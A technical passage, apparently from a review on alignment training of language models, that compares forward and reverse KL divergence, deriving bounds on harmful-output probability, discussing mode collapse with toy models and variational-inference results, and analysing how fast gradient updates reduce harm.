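An exact match is out of reach, so the useful question is how much harm a close fit can contain. Let g be the filtered target, h the policy's residual harmful probability π(H), and g′ the policy's own distribution over accepted outputs. A user would see g′ if a perfect checker rejected every harmful output and the policy tried again until one passed. Each attempt passes with probability 1 − h, the acceptance rate.

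For an accepted output, π(y) = (1 − h) · g′(y), and therefore

log[g(y)/π(y)] = log[g(y)/g′(y)] − log(1 − h).

Averaging both sides over g gives the identity that Kim and colleagues prove:

KL(g||π) = KL(g||g′) − log(acceptance rate).

The forward KL splits into an error in the proportions among accepted outputs and a charge for the rejected ones. The error in proportions cannot be negative, so if the total is ε, then −log(1 − h) is at most ε, and

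π(H) ≤ 1 − e^(−ε).

At ε = 0.1, the policy can put up to 9.5% of its probability on harmful outputs. It reaches that limit when its accepted outputs are in exactly the right proportions, so that harm accounts for the whole misfit. The identity depends only on h, the total probability of harm, so the forward KL is the same whether the 9.5% consists of mild offences or the worst outputs in the set.

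Even an ε of 0.1 is hard to meet for long answers. The divergence between two distributions over whole texts is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so this ε allows an average of only 0.0002 per token in a 500-token answer. An average divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 5, and the bound on harm is then 99.3%, which guarantees almost nothing. The policy's actual harm may be far lower if most of the divergence comes from the choice among acceptable wordings, but one cannot tell from the size of the forward KL whether it does.

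### The bound under reverse KL

Reverse KL needs a target with some harm in it, since it is infinite otherwise. Let t be the target's harm, p(H). Sort the outputs into a harmful group and a safe one. Inside the harmful group, the policy's probability for an output is h times its share of the group, and the target's is t times its share. The logarithm of the ratio therefore splits into log(h/t) plus a comparison of shares. The safe group splits in the same way, and averaging over the policy gives

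KL(π||p) = h · log(h/t) + (1 − h) · log[(1 − h)/(1 − t)] + (divergence in shares within the groups).

The divergence in shares cannot be negative, so the group terms alone are at most ε. Solving for h gives the largest harm that a reverse KL of ε allows. Swapping the policy and target gives the forward bound, which reduces to 1 − e^(−ε) when t is zero. The table shows both bounds for a target with one harmful output in a million.

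| Divergence ε | Most harm allowed by forward KL | Most harm allowed by reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.10% | 0.023% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 41% |

Reverse KL gives the tighter bound in every row, though 1.2% is still 12,000 times the harm in the target. It is tighter because excess harm increases reverse KL by an extra logarithmic factor. When the model's harm h is small but far above the target's harm t, the excess adds about h to forward KL and about h · [log(h/t) − 1] to reverse KL. For 1% harm against a target of one in a million, these amounts are 0.010 and 0.082. Reducing the target's harm by another factor of a million raises the reverse KL amount only to 0.22.

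The advantage nearly vanishes when harm is rare. Doubling the harm from one in a million to two in a million adds 0.0000003 to the forward KL and 0.0000004 to the reverse KL. To guarantee that a policy stayed below two in a million, a developer would have to reduce one of the divergences below its corresponding value. No stopping rule based on the training loss could detect when that had happened.

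The reverse bound can also be expressed in terms of reward, because a policy with a reverse KL of ε has a penalised reward β · ε below the best possible. In the running example, a one-in-a-million target requires β ≈ 0.086, and a policy with 1.2% harm has a penalised reward only 0.0086 below the best possible, on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

### Why equal values of ε are not a fair comparison

The two entries in the row for ε = 0.1 describe different policies. The policy with 1.2% harm has a reverse KL of 0.1 and a forward KL of 0.012, while the policy with 9.5% harm has a forward KL of 0.1 and a reverse KL of 1.0. Setting both divergences to 0.1 therefore holds the reverse-KL method to a much stricter standard of harm, so the row is not evidence that reverse-KL training is eight times safer.

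A developer doesn't choose ε either. Training lowers the divergence until the model or the optimiser can't reduce it further, and the smallest forward KL that a model can reach may be larger or smaller than its smallest reverse KL. The bounds limit the harm for a known ε, but which method leaves less harm depends on how a model that can't fit the target exactly divides its error between producing harmful outputs and losing good ones. Working that out requires knowing how heavily each divergence penalises the loss of good outputs.

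### What it costs to lose good outputs

Suppose the target contains ten equally good outputs, each with a probability of 10%, and the policy puts all its probability on one of them. The reverse KL is only ln 10, or about 2.3, even though the policy has dropped nine tenths of the target. If the policy instead gives each of the other nine outputs a probability of one in a million, the forward KL is about 10.1, and it grows without limit as those probabilities fall toward zero.

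By the reverse bound, when the target has one-in-a-million harm, dropping nine of the ten outputs carries the same reverse KL penalty as keeping all ten and adding 20% harm. Dropping five carries a penalty of ln 2, or 0.69, the same as adding 6.8% harm. If a model can remove its harm only by giving up variety, minimising reverse KL will often lead it to do so, whereas minimising forward KL usually won't.

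In *TMPO*, a paper on image generators, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) find the same asymmetry in the training signal. Apart from any KL penalty, a policy-gradient method such as GRPO scores an output by how far its reward exceeds the group average. This score does not depend on how often the policy produces the output, so there is no direct penalty when a good output becomes rare. Li and colleagues instead score an output by the logarithm of the ratio of its target probability to its policy probability, with both probabilities rescaled within a group of 27 samples. They prove that this score, averaged over the rescaled target, is a forward KL within that group. The score rises without limit as an output becomes rare, but only outputs in the group are scored, so a good output that the policy has stopped producing does not benefit.

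β sets the rate at which reverse KL trades variety against harm. With a pass-or-fail reward,

KL(π||p) = KL(π||π₀) + π(H)/β + a constant.

Halving β doubles the penalty for harm but doesn't change the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Dymetman compares two policies over five outputs, three of them accepted. The first policy's outputs pass the checker 93% of the time, and its accepted outputs have the same proportions as in the filtered target. The second policy's outputs pass 98% of the time, but it puts 88% of its probability on a single output. The first policy's divergence from the reference model is 0.44, and the second's is 1.22. The second policy therefore has the lower reverse KL when the 0.05 difference in pass rate, divided by β, exceeds the 0.78 difference in divergence, which happens below β ≈ 0.064. The forward KL to the filtered target is 0.07 for the first policy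 and 0.91 for the second.

### Between the two directions

The α-divergences join the two directions, and for them Kruszewski and colleagues prove an equation that they call the support decomposition. For a filtered target g and any α between 0 and 1,

D_α(π, g) = [1 − (1 − h)^α]/[α(1 − α)] + (1 − h)^α · D_α(g′, g).

The bracketed fraction is a leakage penalty, which depends only on the total probability of rejected outputs. The remaining term is a shape divergence, which measures errors in the relative probabilities of accepted outputs. As α goes to 0, the forward end, the leakage penalty tends to −log(1 − h), where 1 − h is the total probability of accepted outputs, and the equation becomes Kim and colleagues' identity. As α goes to 1, the reverse end, the penalty tends to infinity if the policy puts any probability on harmful outputs, while the shape divergence stays finite.

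This explains why, in the three-output case, forward KL was lower for the policy that puts 34% probability on the rejected output than for the one that puts 10% there. The 34% policy splits the rest evenly between the two accepted outputs, as the target does. The 10% policy gives them 80% and 10%.

| α | 34% rejected: leakage | 34% rejected: shape | 10% rejected: leakage | 10% rejected: shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
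| Forward end | 0.42 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 34.1 | 0 | 10.0 | 0.31 |

At the forward end, the lopsided policy's leakage penalty is 0.31 lower but its shape penalty is 0.46 higher, so it ranks worse overall. The ranking reverses at α ≈ 0.29. Close to the reverse end, the leakage penalty is roughly h/(1 − α), so at α = 0.99 each percentage point of rejected output adds about 1 to the divergence, and shape hardly matters. Raising α towards 1 therefore has much the same effect as lowering β, and Kruszewski and colleagues vary α in this way when they train models to write mathematical proofs.

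### A model with 27 possible outputs

Dymetman built a misspecified model small enough to calculate everything exactly. Its vocabulary is 0, 1 and 2, and every output is three tokens long, so there are 27 possible sequences. The checker accepts the nine whose first and last tokens match. The reference model conditions each token on all the earlier ones, with randomly generated, mildly uneven probabilities, and 35% of its outputs pass.

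The policy is a bigram model, so each token depends only on the one before it. It therefore cannot represent the filtered target, in which the first token determines the third. Dymetman fitted this policy to the filtered target using forward KL. The reverse-KL fits maximised penalised reward, which meant fitting the policy to tilted targets with smaller and smaller β.

The best forward-KL fit passes the checker only 39% of the time, four percentage points more than the reference model. Minimising forward KL makes a bigram model copy the target's frequencies for neighbouring tokens, so the policy learns how often each last token follows each middle one. It then draws the last token using only the middle one, so the first and last tokens agree only by chance. If all nine accepted sequences were equally likely under the target, they would agree a third of the time. By the acceptance-rate identity,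 about 0.94 of the forward KL of 1.02 comes from rejected outputs. Only 0.08 comes from wrong proportions among accepted outputs, so the fit preserved almost all of their variety.

The reverse-KL fits did the opposite. The next table includes entropy, which measures how spread out the policy is. Entropy is about 3.1 for the reference model and 2.0 for the filtered target.

| β | Entropy | Most probable sequences |
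|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | (0,0,0) 37%, the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | (0,0,0) 63%, (1,1,1) 20%, (2,2,2) 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | (0,0,0) 97%, the next two about 2% together |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | (0,0,0) 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | (0,0,0) 99.6% |

At β = 0.2 the policy compensates for its short memory by repeating the previous token, because any sequence of three identical tokens passes the filter. As β shrinks further, the share of accepted outputs approaches 100%, but nearly all of them are the same sequence. The forward KL from the filtered target rises to 6.3, six times that of the forward-KL fit.

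Dymetman attributes the collapse to misspecification, which explains only part of it. A bigram policy that never fails the checker can keep at most three sequences, one for each middle token, because the middle token alone has to determine both its neighbours. Misspecification therefore forces a fully valid policy to drop at least six of the nine accepted sequences, but the policy could still keep three instead of one. The three sequences of identical tokens hold about 51% of the filtered target, so a policy that kept all three in the right proportions would have a reverse KL of about −log 0.51, or 0.67, at small β. A policy that kept only (0,0,0), which holds about a third of the target, would have a reverse KL of about 1.1. The three-sequence policy scores better on the objective at every β, but gradient ascent failed to find it.

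Another of Dymetman's tests also suggests that the optimiser is a cause of the collapse. Even when the policy could see both earlier tokens, and so could represent the filtered target exactly, it still collapsed when trained at small β. The early pressure to pass the checker drove the policy towards a single sequence before it could get near the target. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

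The pattern held for eight randomly generated reference models, whose outputs passed between 25% and 42% of the time. On average, 43% of outputs from the forward-KL fits passed, compared with 99.6% from the reverse-KL policies at β = 0.02. The reverse-KL policies' entropy averaged 0.23 but varied a good deal between runs, so some collapsed less completely than others. The same bigram family also contains compromises between these two extremes. Dymetman fitted one policy by minimising total variation distance and got within 0.37 of the filtered target. A policy's probability of harmful output can exceed its target's by at most that distance, so at least 63% of this policy's outputs pass.

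Dymetman summed over all 27 sequences, so these results contain no sampling noise. The forward-KL problem is also convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a false minimum, and 39% is the validity of the best forward-KL fit. The experiment therefore proves that a forward-KL fit can leave most of the rejected probability in place even when the same model could remove nearly all of it. It cannot show how often this happens in language models, or on what scale. A transformer, the design behind current language models, can use the first token when choosing the last, and would learn this rule easily. The rejected outputs here also started with 65% of the total probability. They survived the forward-KL fit because the policy lacked the information to determine which last token the checker would reject. A large model that can detect a harmful continuation as it writes does not have that limitation,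 though it may have others that do not appear in a model with 21 adjustable numbers.

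## Approximate inference: what is known about tails and missed modes

In Dymetman's toy model, the forward-KL fit kept most of the rejected outputs, while the reverse-KL fits kept almost none of them but lost variety. Statisticians had described both patterns years earlier, and the labels "mass-covering" and "mode-seeking" come from their work. A Bayesian analysis produces a posterior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities given the data, which is often too complicated to calculate with. Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest distribution in a simpler family, as measured by a divergence. The simpler distribution corresponds to the policy and the posterior to the target.

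### One bell curve and two peaks

Take a target that is an equal mixture of two Gaussians (bell curves), centred at −4 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. The policy is a single Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Minimising forward KL means maximising the target's average of

log π(x) = −log σ − (x − μ)²/(2σ²) − a constant.

Setting the derivatives to zero makes μ the mean of the target and σ² its variance. The mean is 0. The variance is 17, which is 1 from the spread within each peak plus 4² from the peaks' distance from the centre, so σ is about 4.12.

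Reverse KL has no such simple solution, but *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves a special case. If the peaks do not overlap, a policy that reproduces one of them exactly has a reverse KL of −log of that peak's weight. The overlap here is negligible, so the value is ln 2, or 0.69, for either peak. The best Gaussian centred at 0 has a reverse KL of 1.87, so the optimum is to match one peak and leave out the other.

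| Distribution | Probability between −1 and 1 | Probability beyond ±8 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.13% | 0.003% | 0 | 0 |
| Forward-KL fit (mean 0, σ = 4.12) | 19% | 5.2% | 0.72 | 2.10 |
| Reverse-KL fit (mean 4, σ = 1) | 0.13% | 0.003% | 15.3 | 0.69 |

The forward-KL fit is densest at 0, where the target's density is about 1/1,500 of its peak density. If the outputs near 0 were harmful, this fit would produce them in a fifth of its samples. The reverse-KL fit would produce them no more often than the target does, but it leaves out half of the target. If the policy had a second bell curve, it could match the target, and the two fits would no longer differ.

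### Zero-avoiding and zero-forcing

Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, showed how these two solutions fit into the α-family. Minka numbers the family in the opposite order, so the values here are converted to put forward KL at 0 and reverse KL at 1. The family also includes values below 0 and above 1.

At α = 0 and below, the divergences are zero-avoiding, which means the policy must give some probability to everything that the target contains. At α = 1 and above, they are zero-forcing, which means the policy must have zero probability wherever the target does. Minka compares the first rule to avoiding false negatives and the second to avoiding false positives. Between 0 and 1, the policy tends to cover several modes but leaves out those far from the main mass. Zero-forcing fits keep the mode with the largest total probability, which may be a low, broad peak rather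 than the highest one. Minka adds that reverse KL settles on one of two identical peaks only if they are far enough apart. This is consistent with the result of Omura and colleagues, whose reverse-KL fit stretched across both peaks.

In Minka's smallest example, two binary variables always agree. Both are 0 with probability 1/4 and both are 1 with probability 3/4, but the policy has to choose them independently. The forward-KL fit gives each variable its correct frequencies, so (0,0) gets 1/16, (1,1) gets 9/16 and the two mismatches get 3/16 each. This puts 3/8 of the policy's probability on outcomes that the target rules out. The reverse-KL fit always chooses (1,1), which avoids the mismatches but misses (0,0), a quarter of the target's probability. Every α from 1/2 upwards gives the same fit as reverse KL.

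Forward KL does better when the task is to estimate the probability of a large region. Minka fitted a Gaussian to each of 210 random mixtures of two Gaussians and compared the probability of a positive number under the fit and under the target. The average error was smallest with forward KL, because exclusive (zero-forcing) fits tended to put all their probability on one side of zero. Estimating π(H) is a similar problem, but harmful outputs are rare, whereas the regions in this test usually held a sizeable share of the target's probability. Minka advises that any divergence will do if the family fits the target well, that an exclusive one is safest if it fits badly, and that the choice depends on the purpose in intermediate cases.

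### Variances and tails

Forward and reverse KL can also give different fits when the target has only one peak. Suppose two quantities each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the policy has to treat them as independent. The forward-KL fit gives both the correct variance of 1. The reverse-KL fit gives each the variance it has when the other is held fixed, 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, because a wider independent fit would often produce combinations that are very unlikely under the target. Reverse KL usually underestimates variance in this way.

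Fitting by reverse KL does not always make standard deviations too small. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, used it to fit independent Gaussians to a standard teaching example, a model of the effects of coaching in eight schools. The model has a parameter for how much the effects differ between schools. When it is near zero, all eight effects are squeezed together, so the posterior is shaped like a funnel. The fit did not cover the narrow end, overestimated the parameter and gave all eight effects standard deviations that were too large. Rewriting the model to remove the funnel brought the fit much closer to the truth.

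A small divergence does not guarantee the right variance either. In *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019) construct pairs of single-peaked distributions where the reverse KL is below 0.12 but the target's variance can exceed the policy's by any factor. The policy is a standard Gaussian, and the target is a Student t-distribution with slightly more than two degrees of freedom, which has a similar centre but much heavier tails. About 1% of the target's probability lies beyond ±10, where the Gaussian has a probability of about 10⁻²³.

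Swapping the two distributions, so that the target is Gaussian and the policy is heavy-tailed, gives the case that matters more for safety. The forward KL is then below 0.12, the same as the reverse KL before the swap, although the policy puts about 1% of its probability where the target has practically none. The reverse KL now grows without limit as the policy's degrees of freedom approach two. Forward KL can therefore be small when the policy has a heavy tail that the target lacks, and reverse KL can be small in the opposite case.

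In another construction by Huggins and colleagues, a zero-avoiding divergence stays below 0.4 while both the mean and the variance are arbitrarily wrong. That divergence is never smaller than forward KL, so a small forward KL does not rule out such errors. This is because KL depends on the probability of each output, not on how far apart the outputs are. Moving 1% of the probability from 10 to 1,000,000 can leave the divergence unchanged while raising the mean by about 10,000.

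These results do not contradict the bounds on π(H), because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a mean or variance can be arbitrarily large. They would apply to expected damage, because if a few outputs could do a million times as much damage as the rest, a policy could be close to its target in KL and still have far higher expected damage than the target.

With extra assumptions, a small KL can guarantee accurate moments. *Practical bounds on the error of Bayesian posterior approximations* (2018) shows that a small KL gives accurate means when neither distribution's variance is too large. *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression* (2020) proves that, for one widely used class of regression models, a small enough KL guarantees accurate means and variances at each point. These results give no comparable guarantee for a language model unless someone can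 limit how much damage its rare outputs do.

### Importance weights as a test of the fit

Statisticians also use the fitted distribution q as a proposal, a source of samples for estimating averages under the target p. They draw outputs from q and give each output y an importance weight, p(y)/q(y), which corrects for sampling from q instead of p. The correction works only if q produces outputs everywhere that p has appreciable probability.

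The two-peaked target shows why. The weights should average 1. If the proposal is the reverse-KL fit at 4, practically every draw lands near 4 and has a weight of 0.5, so the estimate is half the true value and looks extremely precise because the weights barely vary. The probability of a draw below −4, the centre of the missing peak, is about 6 in 10¹⁶. With the forward-KL fit as the proposal, the weights vary more, but 1,000 draws give the correct value of 1 with a standard error of about 0.04. The variance of the estimate depends on the sum of p(y)²/q(y), which becomes huge wherever q is much smaller than p. Minka shows that the best proposal for estimating the target's total mass minimises a divergence beyond forward KL on the zero-avoiding side, at α = −1. A mass-covering fit that produces too many bad samples to be a good policy can therefore still be a good proposal, because the weights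 discount those samples.

Yao and colleagues test an approximation by fitting a curve to the largest importance weights in a sample. The curve gives k̂, an estimate of k, which measures how heavy the tail of the weights is. Averages of the weights raised to a power are finite only for powers below 1/k. At values below 0.5, the weights have a finite variance and the approximation counts as good; between 0.5 and 0.7, it is usable. Above 0.7, *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) recommends a warning that the estimates are likely to be unstable.

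They tried the test on four models, all fitted by reverse KL:

| Model | k̂ | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 100 coefficients | 0.61 | Rose to 4.4 when a looser rule stopped training earlier |
| Logistic regression | Generally rose with the correlation between inputs | Errors grew sharply around 0.7 |
| Eight schools | 1.00 | Fell to 0.64 after the model was rewritten |
| Leukaemia classification, 7,129 inputs, 72 patients | 9.8 | The fit missed one of two peaks |

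In the logistic regression, predictive accuracy on new data, the usual check, improved as the fit got worse, because the correlation that worsened the fit also made prediction easier.

The k̂ test can fail to detect a missing mode. Yao and colleagues describe a target with 80% of its probability in one peak and 20% in another, far away. A fit that reproduces only the larger peak gives every draw the same weight, 0.8. The weights have no heavy tail, so k̂ is 0, even though the fit misses a fifth of the target. Any measure computed only from the fit's own samples, including reverse KL, has the same limitation. Likewise, one cannot tell from a language model's samples which good outputs it has stopped producing.

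A small k̂ does not prove that a fit is good, even when no mode is missing. Huggins and colleagues found poor fits with small k̂ values. *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024), which estimates distances to exploding stars, found no visible relation between k̂ and the errors in those estimates.

### Mass-covering objectives in high dimension

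The standard illustrations use only one or two dimensions. In *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference*, Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues (2021) tested whether the same lessons hold in higher dimensions. In their simplest experiment, they fitted Gaussians with independent coordinates to a Gaussian target in which every pair of coordinates has a correlation of 0.5, and raised the number of dimensions from 1 to 50. They calculated the best fit exactly, so the results could not be due to optimisation error.

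The effect at 50 dimensions can be worked out by hand. The forward-KL fit gives every coordinate the right variance, as before, but it treats the coordinates as independent, while the target's tend to move together. For draws from the target, the squared distance from the mean, adjusted for the target's correlations, averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. For draws from the forward-KL fit it averages 98, so the target is about e²⁴ times less dense at a typical draw from the fit than at one of its own. For the reverse-KL fit, which has variances of 0.51, the average is 50. The forward-KL fit is mass-covering in the sense that its density is nowhere zero, but nearly all its samples fall where the target's samples almost never do.

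Those samples make forward KL hard to estimate. The importance weights still average 1, but a typical weight is about 1/5,800, so the average depends on rare draws with enormous weights. These draws dominate an estimate of forward KL from samples of the fit, because it contains w · log w, where w is the weight. Reverse KL contains only log w, which is far less extreme. The number of samples needed for a reliable average grows like exp[k/(1 − k)²], which is about 2,400 at k = 0.7 and 10³⁹ at k = 0.9. With fewer samples, the estimate is usually too low and its gradient is biased. Dhaka and colleagues confirmed that bias and variance rose steeply with dimension for forward KL and only moderately for reverse KL.

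They then fitted models to real datasets. The forward-KL fits started from the finished reverse-KL solution and used 200 draws per update, compared with 10 for reverse KL. The table gives the log-likelihood of held-out data (higher is better) for their fits and for a slow simulation method used as the reference.

| Dataset | Dimensions | Simulation | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
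| dogs | 5 | −71.1 | −71.2 | −110 |
| arK | 7 | −32.4 | −34.3 | −35.2 |
| mesquite | 8 | −1,681 | −2,512 | −∞ |
| nes1996 | 11 | −412.9 | −412.8 | −2,140.5 |
| diamonds | 26 | 22.1 | −2.6 | −3,196.6 |
| radon | 90 | −234.4 | −353.0 | −377.4 |

Reverse KL gave better predictions on every dataset, though forward KL gave better estimates of means and variances in low dimensions. More flexible families made the optimisation harder. With normalising flows, which transform a simple distribution into a complicated one, for most step sizes forward KL converged only in two dimensions. Dhaka and colleagues did not test neural networks as the models being fitted.

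Their difficulty comes from estimating forward KL with samples from the fitted distribution. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this because its training examples come from the target distribution. Distributional policy gradient usually has the same difficulty because it reweights samples from the current policy. Reward-weighted likelihood has a milder version. Its weights are bounded if the reward is bounded, but at β = 0.1 a sample with reward 1 still gets about 22,000 times the weight of a sample with reward 0, so if the reference model rarely succeeds, a few samples determine the whole fit.

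### Is the policy too simple for its target?

Researchers have applied the two-peaked picture to language models mostly in distillation, where a small student model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger teacher. *f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2023) attributes "mode averaging" to forward KL and "mode collapsing" to reverse KL. Kim and Baek (2026), in *Explain in Your Own Words*, illustrate the difference with a student that can have only one peak.

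A language model has no such restriction. It can begin half its answers with "Yes" and half with "No" and continue each sensibly, which gives it two separate modes with nothing in between. At a single position, a softmax with freely adjustable scores can match any distribution that gives every token some probability. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) derives how each divergence changes with the score of token v:

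Forward KL: π(v) − p(v)

Reverse KL: π(v) · [log(π(v)/p(v)) − KL(π||p)]

The forward expression is zero for every token only if π equals p. The reverse expression is zero for every token only if the ratio π(v)/p(v) is the same for all tokens, and that ratio must be 1 because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. If the scores can vary freely, both directions therefore have the same single stationary point, π = p. This is the main argument against applying the Gaussian picture to language models.

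*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues in response that the equivalence holds only if the student has enough capacity and training reaches the optimum, and that both conditions are rare when the vocabulary is large and the student is much smaller than the teacher. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) makes a more cautious prediction about forward KL, that it leads to averaging between modes only where the student is less expressive than the teacher.

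Alignment training usually starts from a policy of the same size as the reference model, so the capacity gap is smaller than in distillation, but some gap remains. To match the tilted target, the policy has to multiply the reference model's probability for each next token by the average of exp(r/β) over everything the reference model might write after it. In effect, the policy has to predict the reward from an unfinished answer. If the harm depends on a detail that appears only later, or that the policy cannot detect, the policy may be as limited as Dymetman's bigram model.

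### Does harm lie between or beside the good modes?

A bell curve that covers −4 and 4 on a number line must also cover 0. Texts have no such order, and relabelling every output would leave KL unchanged. Which outputs count as "between" two modes depends on which probabilities the policy cannot raise or lower separately. In Minka's binary example, the mismatches are between the two modes only because the policy chooses the variables independently. The nearest equivalent in text would be an answer that combines the opening of one good answer with the ending of another. Such a mixture is often incoherent but need not be harmful.

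*Identify, Isolate, and Purge* (2025), which uses distillation to reduce errors in models that read images and text, asserts that forward KL pushes a large model into "void spaces" between modes. This happens when a single Gaussian is fitted to several modes, but extending the claim to a large model would need evidence that the model cannot keep the modes apart.

The case for harm is stronger in the tail of unlikely tokens beside the good modes. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* gives an illustrative calculation in which 3% of the probability at each step is on implausible tokens. A 500-token answer will then almost certainly contain at least one, and the model continues from its own mistake. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization*, also argue that forward KL overestimates the long tail of text. The common remedy is to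 delete the least likely tokens before each draw. They compare this to reverse KL because both keep the output in the region where the model assigns high probability.

Deleting unlikely tokens removes most gibberish, but it does not remove a fluent answer to a dangerous question if each token is likely given the ones before it. Such an answer is better described as a separate mode, which the reference model learned from its training data.

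The labels "mass-covering" and "mode-seeking" can mislead about harm, because a mode-seeking fit can be more harmful than its target. Suppose a faulty reward leaves a target with one harmful mode of 30% and seven good modes of 10% each, and the policy can represent only one mode. By the result in *CoDMD*, the reverse KL is −ln 0.3, or 1.2, for the harmful mode and −ln 0.1, or 2.3, for any of the good ones, so the best reverse-KL fit is entirely harmful. If the target had a single good mode of 70%, the best fit would be that mode, and the harm would be gone. Mode-seeking therefore helps in this setting only when the target's harmful modes are each smaller than its largest good mode.

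### Does training reach the optimum?

A policy that could match its target may still fall short of it in training, and the expressions for a single token show one reason. Suppose the target gives a good token 10% and the policy has let it fall to one in a million, with the other tokens in the right proportions. The gradient with respect to that token's score has a size of about 0.1 under forward KL. Under reverse KL it is about 0.0000116, or 8,600 times smaller, because it is multiplied by the policy's own probability for the token. Both objectives would eventually restore the token, but if training ends before reverse KL does so, the result can look like a preference for one mode even though the optimum contains all of them.

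Experiments on language models find differences in the expected direction. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) finds that reverse KL lowers the entropy of student models, although in its theoretical analysis the bias towards modes disappears when the teacher's distribution is flat. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025), a research blog post, reports that reinforcement learning tended to collapse onto one mode even when the target resembled ordinary pre-training data. This collapse improved reverse KL and worsened forward KL. The post gives no figures, and neither source measured harmful outputs.

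*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) compared student models after distillation and again after further training with GRPO. After distillation alone, reverse KL gave higher average accuracy than forward KL, but an equal or lower chance that at least one of several samples was correct. In one comparison, both students learned from their own outputs and were tested on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. During GRPO, the reverse-KL student's score fell from about 45% to 36%, while the forward-KL student's rose from about 40% to 45%. The paper attributes the decline to the reverse-KL student's lower entropy, which left it fewer alternatives to explore.

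## Analysis of training updates: which harmful outputs a gradient reaches

Forward KL is much faster than reverse KL at restoring a good output that has become rare, but not at removing a rare harmful one. Its gradient is the gap between the policy's probability and the target's. If the policy gives a harmful output a probability of one in a million and the target gives it less, the gap is at most one in a million.

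### The push on one output

Suppose every output has its own freely adjustable softmax score. One gradient step changes the score of output y in proportion to

Weighted likelihood: d(y) − π(y)

Policy gradient: π(y) · [r(y) − average reward]

Here d(y) is the output's share of the weighted training data, and the average reward is the current policy's.

If filtering has removed a harmful output from the data, d(y) is zero and its score falls by π(y). Training makes the outputs in the data more likely, and the harmful one becomes less likely because probabilities must sum to 1. If the data still contains the output with a small positive weight, as in reward-weighted regression, its score rises whenever its share of the data exceeds its current probability.

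The policy gradient can directly lower the probability of a harmful output, but only if the output scores below the average reward. An output that scores above the average gains probability even if better outputs exist. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three outputs whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% was close to the best output after 100 updates. One that started with 1%, 5% and 94% first moved towards the second output and needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. If that second output were a subtly harmful answer that the reward model marked down only slightly, the policy would favour it for most of its training.

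### How fast harm falls

The case with one safe and one harmful output can be solved exactly. Let h be the probability of the harmful output, and let the rewards be 1 and 0. Each method moves the two scores by equal and opposite amounts, so the log-odds of harm, log[h/(1 − h)], change at these rates:

Plain reward: −2h(1 − h)

Forward KL to a harm-free target: −2h

Reverse KL to a tilted target: −2h(1 − h) · L

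L is the policy's log-odds of harm minus the target's. Time here means the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate.

A small change in the log-odds changes h by h(1 − h) times that amount. When h is small, plain reward and forward KL therefore both reduce it at a rate of about 2h². So 1/h grows by about 2 per unit of time, and after a long time T, h is about 1/(2T). Each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as long as the one before.

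Reverse KL has the extra factor L, the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's odds of harm to the target's. If the probability of harm is 1% under the policy and one in a million under the target, L is about 9.2. L shrinks as the policy approaches the target, so the advantage fades. The table gives the time needed to reduce the probability of harm from 10%. The last two columns use a tilted target with a one-in-a-million probability of harm (β ≈ 0.086).

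| Harm reached | Plain reward | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47 | 46 | 5 | 55 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 500 | 64 | 750 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 920 | 10,600 |

The last two columns describe the same path at different speeds. Developers maximise penalised reward, which equals a constant minus β times the reverse KL, so its gradient is β times the size of the reverse KL gradient. At the start of training, β · L is exactly 1, and penalised reward reduces harm as fast as plain reward. After that it is slower, because the penalty offsets more and more of the reward gradient. Reverse KL therefore has a logarithmic advantage only if developers minimise the divergence itself or raise the learning rate to compensate for β.

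Mei and colleagues prove the 1/T rate for any finite number of outputs. With plain reward and exact gradients, the shortfall from the maximum reward after T updates is at most a constant divided by T. For learning rates up to 1, it is eventually at least Δ²/(6T), where Δ is the reward gap between the best output and the next best. They also prove that an entropy bonus, which acts like a KL penalty towards a uniform reference model, makes the policy approach its optimum exponentially. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) starts from these two rates.

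Exponential convergence is still slow for rare harmful outputs, because its rate is proportional to the smallest probability of any output. In the two-output case, when the harmful output's probability is already near its target of one in a million, training with reverse KL takes about 500,000 units of time to close 63% of the remaining gap in log-odds.

All these rates assume plain gradient steps. Most developers use Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. With exact gradients, Adam would keep the steps roughly constant as h fell, and harm would shrink much faster than 1/T. But in practice gradients are estimated from samples, and sampling noise largely determines their size.

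### When the gradient comes from samples

REINFORCE samples an output, subtracts a baseline b from its reward, and changes the score of every output y by

(reward of the sample − b) · [1 if y is the sample, otherwise 0, minus π(y)].

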